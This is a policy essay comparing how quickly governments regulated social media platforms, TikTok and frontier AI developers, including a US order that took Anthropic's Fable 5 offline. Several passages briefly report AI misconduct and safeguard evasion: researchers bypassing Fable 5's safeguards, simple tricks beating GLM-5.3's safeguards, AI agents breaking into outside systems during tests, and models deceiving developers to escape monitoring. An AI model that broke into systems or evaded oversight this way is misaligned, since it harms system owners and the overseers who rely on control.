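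These figures are compatible. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so 4.7 million accounts is nearly two each, and a child who lost three accounts but kept a fourth still counts as an account holder. The first survey ran into December, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already started closing accounts, so it may have missed part of the fall. On the other hand, some children may now hide their accounts from parents or interviewers, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

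In some of the more basic failures, platforms invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check, and let them repeat it until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. In March 2026 the regulator announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on any enforcement by the middle of the year (eSafety, 2026). Four companies own all five platforms, which is why eSafety could examine them within four months. Having so few firms made breaches easier to find, but it did not reduce the incentive to commit them, because each company loses future customers if it complies fully.

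### The stalemate in Congress

Before social media existed, Congress imposed one duty through the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by banning under-13s and accepting whatever age a user typed in.

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen testified to the Senate in October, and in February 2022 two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Its central provision, a duty of care, would require companies to act with reasonable caution to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, such as eating disorders and depression.

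The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure it would not lead to free speech violations, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The next year, Congress passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, on sexual images posted without consent.

On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs, but would not impose a duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a late compromise that let states keep stricter laws, many of which an earlier draft would have overridden.

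In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of KOSA that included the duty of care. The bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, called the House version "toothless". Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay was more hopeful, telling The Record that the two versions had never been closer. The House had accepted, for example, that platforms should be responsible for what they ought to know about a user's age, not only what they actually know.

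Congress was also short of time. On 21 July the two chambers had 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). A bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 has to start again. Blackburn had also tried to tie KOSA to a law the White House wanted, which would override some state AI laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). This brought in a new ally but gave opponents of that AI policy a reason to object to KOSA.

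### The TikTok law

Congress moved much faster against one company. On 5 March 2024 members of the House introduced a bill to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. The House passed it on 13 March, and President Joe Biden signed a revised version on 24 April, 50 days after the original bill was introduced.

Regulation of TikTok came seven years after its launch in 2017 and nearly four years after President Trump tried to restrict it by executive order in August 2020. Courts ruled that he had exceeded his emergency powers, and ByteDance then negotiated with the government through 2021 and 2022 without reaching agreement. That was still faster than action on protecting children from social media, for which the United States has no broad rule.

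The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The sale had to end Chinese control and any cooperation over the algorithm that chooses what users see. Restricting app stores could block most downloads, because nearly every American smartphone gets its apps from Apple or Google. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 for each user who got or kept the app through a violation. With 170 million American users, that could come to $850 billion.

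The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices accepted that a ban would burden users' speech, but found that Congress had a reason unrelated to what people posted, namely that China could use its control over ByteDance to collect data on 170 million Americans. The Court said Congress could single out TikTok because of its size, the amount of data it collected and its exposure to a foreign adversary. It stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate analysis.

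TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day. President Trump, who had promised during his campaign to save the app, took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He postponed the deadline five times, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*.

The sale of TikTok's American business closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15 per cent of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

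The new company licenses its algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. Edward Markey argued in a letter that Congress had wanted to prohibit exactly this kind of continuing relationship (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He has a good case, since the law ruled out "any cooperation" on the algorithm. But the law also let the president decide whether a sale was good enough, and Trump had declared that this one was.

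### Why the duties came late

Lobbying is the most obvious explanation. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photo of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, leaving a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office in March 2026. But the industry was divided over KOSA, and the bill stalled even though Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. The same companies lobbied hard in Brussels and lost. They may have had less influence there because they were foreign. Most of the platforms that Germany, the EU, Britain and Australia regulated were American, and Congress acted fastest against TikTok, a Chinese one. Fewer American jobs and investors depended on TikTok than on Meta, and Meta stood to gain if a rival disappeared.

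Free-speech law explains more of the difference between America and Europe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sees the KIDS Act as an attempt to control what Americans read and send (McKinney 2026, *The House Passed The KIDS Act*). McKinney's colleague argues that platforms would start asking for driving licences or scanning faces, because they could not otherwise tell which users were teenagers. Opponents of KOSA say that companies afraid of fines would delete useful material about eating disorders or being gay. Judges have taken such arguments seriously and blocked several state laws on children and social media, although in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

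The First Amendment cannot explain the whole delay, though. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because the law protected data, so Congress could probably regulate how all platforms collect data without much constitutional trouble. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, and Duball reported in July that the latest House bill was stuck in committee. The First Amendment also does not explain why Germany, which has banned Nazi propaganda for decades, waited until 2017.

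Regulation of social media came slowly partly because people disagreed about the harm. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Their data could show only correlations and covered all screens, including television. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin produced stronger evidence of cause and effect. Facebook had opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so they compared students' mental health at colleges that already had it and colleges that did not yet. Depression rose where Facebook arrived. But the students were adults and the early site had no algorithmic feed, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old on TikTok.

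The companies have better data than any of these researchers. Outsiders learned from a former employee what Facebook knew about teenage girls. The EU requires platforms to share data with researchers, which should reduce this advantage, and it fined X partly for resisting that requirement.

People's attachment to the services affected enforcement more than it affected whether laws passed. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and they jammed the phone lines. Many members took this as proof of the company's power over its users, and a House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to none. But TikTok, which PolitiFact says more than a third of American adults use, was still popular when the ban came due, and the president found it easier to ignore the law than to enforce it. Australia's rule took accounts away from people too young to vote, and 77 per cent of Australians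 supported it in a poll shortly before it passed.

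## Frontier AI: a few developers and the government's first controls

Congress acted against TikTok seven years after the app's launch. The executive branch acted against Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, three days after its release in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the model that evening. But by December 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, though only a few companies made them.

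### The developers

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety pledge at the White House. (Some reports list SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, instead of xAI.) The list is a rough guide to the American industry, since Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models but did not sign. Congressman Scott Franklin said his bill on frontier models covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A few more developers are abroad, mostly in China.

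Few firms develop frontier models because training is expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and newer models cost more. Legislators therefore tend to identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California and New York use 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the states' threshold in nearly four months. These thresholds work like the user thresholds for social media, but they become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

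### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to govern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves and proposed self-regulation. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising young developers, had lobbied against the rules. The two sides compromised in December.

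The duties began on 2 August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold also have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

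California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to include a way to shut them down, and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued partly that it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, which is a reason not to regulate a few producers merely because they are easy to find.

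Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year later, and Anthropic endorsed it. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

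New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, though developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same approach as emerging internationally.

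These laws don't let any of the three states stop a company from releasing a model. They are closer to the 1906 drug law, which required honest labels, than to the 1962 law, which required approval before a drug could be sold.

| Producer rule | Binding from | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | 9 months |
| President Biden's reporting requirement | January 2024 | 14 months |
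| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |

OpenAI had sold access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, so counting from first sale adds about two years to each lag. The lags are shorter if counted from a published warning. In May 2023, 27 months before the EU's duties began, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such an early warning from the makers is unusual in a concentrated industry, since the makers of leaded petrol and PFAS denied or hid the danger. But the AI companies still hold most of the evidence about their own models.

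President Joe Biden's reporting rule for AI developers came early but lasted less than 15 months. He signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and his officials used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Three bills in Congress

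For a while Congress focused more on blocking state AI laws than on writing its own. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was looser than the state laws in some respects. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring.

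On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, pay for independent audits and report incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, the bill would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and would let the government suspend a model's development or release. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

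*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff |
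| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| How the government can stop a release | It can block dangerous models | The Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models | No release without prior approval |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Set by the government | Part of licensing |

MONITOR most closely resembles U.S. drug approval. SAFE would give officials more direct knowledge because its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

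Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other provisions would start 18 months after enactment, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Carmakers had a similar period to prepare, about 16 months between the signing of the 1966 Act and the date most standards applied. But the leading AI companies bring out several new models a year, so they would release several generations before the main tests began.

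All this depends on Congress passing legislation. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. If the bills have not passed by early January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

### What the companies want from Congress

The companies disagree about the law they want, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. OpenAI wants a single national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed getting California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws first, then having Congress adopt them nationwide. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and supports letting the government block dangerous models. It opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.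 Google proposes an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on open-weight models.

In September OpenAI urged congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to an email reported by Punchbowl News and later described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Aircraft makers also asked Congress for a law and waited five years for it.

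Campaign money went to both opponents and supporters of strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political groups.

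As Olson's theory predicts, these few firms easily funded campaigns, but not all on the same side. Some expect to gain from regulation, or at least to lose less than their rivals. In Wilson's terms, the politics of frontier AI is partly a fight between interest groups, not only one between an industry and the public.

A company can also support regulation in general without supporting a strict law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and some state laws would have lapsed. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its insistence on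 a court is easier to understand given what had happened to the company in June.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, then began to plan some oversight. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

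The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that the director of the NSA could decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". They had the same deadline to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days. The 30 days are counted back from the date when a company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports described them as 30 days before public release, which could come weeks later. A leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

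By its own terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval, and it gives no one a right to enforce it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three gaps: developers could decline to take part, the NSA might define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

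Anthropic released two versions of its new model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards. A source close to the company said to Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night about a report by its own researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it refused. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both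 models down. That deadline is probably the origin of the false claim that the models went offline within 90 minutes.

The binding order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The Commerce Department had used its export powers to bar any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from having access. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone.

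Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It thought the government was worried about a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In later tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers also got Fable 5 to show how one flaw could be exploited, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was out of proportion.

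The government argued that Mythos had set a new level of danger that no other company's model had reached. A source familiar with officials' thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said none of this would have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but the company selected and published it itself. The government has published nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two accounts.

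Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about ways round its safeguards. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed such promises in his letter lifting the restrictions, according to a DW article based on a Reuters report.

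The shutdown lasted 18 days from order to withdrawal. Nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly what standard Anthropic had to meet to end it.

### GPT-5.6

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June.

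Accounts of this preview differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each participant. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company "shared" the list of participants with the government. It adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

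The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days. Both companies disliked being handled case by case and pressed the administration to write down a process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### A secret framework and a public pledge

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August they showed it to representatives of more than ten companies at the White House. Shortly before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. 高 reports that the framework covers only closed models, not open-weight ones.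 The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary shared responsibility for it.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters to allies because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

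In September, the six companies signed a public pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", after a meeting with Trump. They agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The pledge had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors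 to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Objections to the administration's approach

Critics on the right and the left both argued that the government's controls were not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order in effect set up an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the Fable 5 ban "chaotic".

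Most of these critics object to how officials used their power, not to government control itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need oversight, and Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But there was no agreed test or threshold, and the order came after the release, when customers already depended on the model. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards officials were applying and why they had restricted Anthropic.

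The legal basis is doubtful too. Congress wrote the export laws to keep goods and technology from foreign adversaries, but officials used them to remove an American product from American customers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is a service and not in itself an export. The decision would also have been hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual procedure for suing a federal agency. If judges treated a model's output as speech, as they treated Daniel Bernstein's source code in the 1990s, the government would probably need clear standards and a quick route to court before it could require a licence. The government withdrew the order before any court considered these questions.

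Retaliation is a plausible motive for the restriction on Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the first complaint came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and two weeks later the administration put a similar restriction on OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. The administration treated the two companies differently, but that could be because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic had refused one. The evidence does not show whether the motive was retaliation, and officials could make this clearer by publishing their reasons.

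The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary, and under the text of the June order, a company that declines to share a model breaks no rule. But the directive to Anthropic was binding, and it came hours after the company had turned down a voluntary request. A person familiar with the events told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

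### Did having few firms make control quick?

The number of firms cannot explain why one branch of government took three days and the other more than four years, because Congress was dealing with the same few firms in the same years and passed nothing. The events of June do seem to show that governments can act fast when an industry has few firms. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product less than five hours after the government sent one letter to one company.

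The executive branch already had a law it could use. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority also used an existing law when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Both agencies restricted a single company and lifted the restriction within a month, after the company made changes.

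National security seems to have mattered as well. Several other unusually fast actions against technology companies, including the law on TikTok and the block on new foreign-made drones, were based on it. Officials have broad powers in this area, and courts are reluctant to second-guess them.

Anthropic's ability to withdraw the model also mattered. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so removing it took a few hours. If the company had released the model for download, a letter sent just as quickly would have achieved little. The administration's framework fits this explanation, because it leaves out open-weight models even though large, well-known companies such as Meta and Nvidia release some of them. If officials had cared mainly about dealing with few firms, they could have included those companies. Withdrawing Fable 5 also did not affect Kimi K2.7, which could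 find the same flaws.

Having few firms did help in other ways. Officials learned of the problem quickly because the companies invest in each other and run and test each other's models. The September pledge needed six signatures, and the task force could agree on deadlines in one meeting, which would be impossible with thousands of developers. These arrangements are negotiated, which suits a small group, but they are not binding.

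The quick measures have not lasted. Biden's reporting requirement ended about a year after it began, and the order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The state laws took much longer to write and demand less, but a change of president does not cancel them. The six companies' pledge gives them until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, with no penalty for missing the deadline. New York's law takes effect the next day, and a company that fails to report a safety incident there can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it happens again.

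## Open-weight AI models and small AI apps: many makers and many copies

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of a government order in June 2026. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5 on a general index of ability, and that Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, matches Fable 5. Amazon researchers had written the report that led to the June order. The index covers general ability, so the new models may still be worse than Fable 5 at hacking, but no order can withdraw them.

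### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Every question to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can record it, filter it, close the account or switch the model off. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can often remove that safeguard, as Ball noted.

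In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but the model kept circulating, much as the encryption program PGP had in the 1990s. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version.

A model's size makes it somewhat harder to copy. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of about seven Nvidia H100 chips, so most people would have to rent the model from a hosting company that officials could find. This obstacle shrinks with time, though. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

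The EU and California laws on frontier developers also cover the largest open-weight models. But a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never learn of an incident it is supposed to report, and cannot stop one.

### How many months behind

Raschka measures how many days an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 on 1 September, 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

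| Estimate | What it compares | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months | December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months | December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

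The gap in hacking ability matters most for safety, and AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. All these figures compare public releases. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the leading laboratories' best models and those anyone can download is probably longer.

About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's tests also show that the model is dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the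 update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Controlling a closed model therefore gives defenders a few months to repair their systems before similar abilities become available to everyone. Legislatures have taken longer than that. Even China's rules on generative AI, the fastest rules for AI producers, came nine months after ChatGPT.

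### Chinese models in American companies

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have adopted them widely. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on this in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November after an inquiry that began in April.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor guide to how many companies use the models. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's models, a fact that became public only when an independent developer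 recognised it.

The chairmen compared these models with Huawei's telephone equipment and DJI's drones, which Washington restricted only after they had spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that copies of a model are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also say that an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions this autumn using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

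The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Under these, the government would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and support American open-weight models. Suppliers would provide an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

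None of this is binding yet, and the restrictions would fall mainly on the companies that use the models, because Moonshot and Alibaba are outside Congress's reach. Like the first federal car safety standards, the contract rule would apply only to companies that sell to the government.

The chairmen's evidence of dependence on Chinese models is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. More American open-weight models would reduce reliance on China, but nobody could recall those models after release either.

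### The case for open weights

A company with its own copy of a model can keep its data private and adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can change or discontinue that copy. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June, which could not have happened with a model they had downloaded. Open-weight models are also cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

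Openness also helps people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, says Washington debated banning open weights in the summer and decided against it.

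People disagree most about security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences built this way can stop millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that update their software slowly, as most hospitals do.

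### Chips as a choke point

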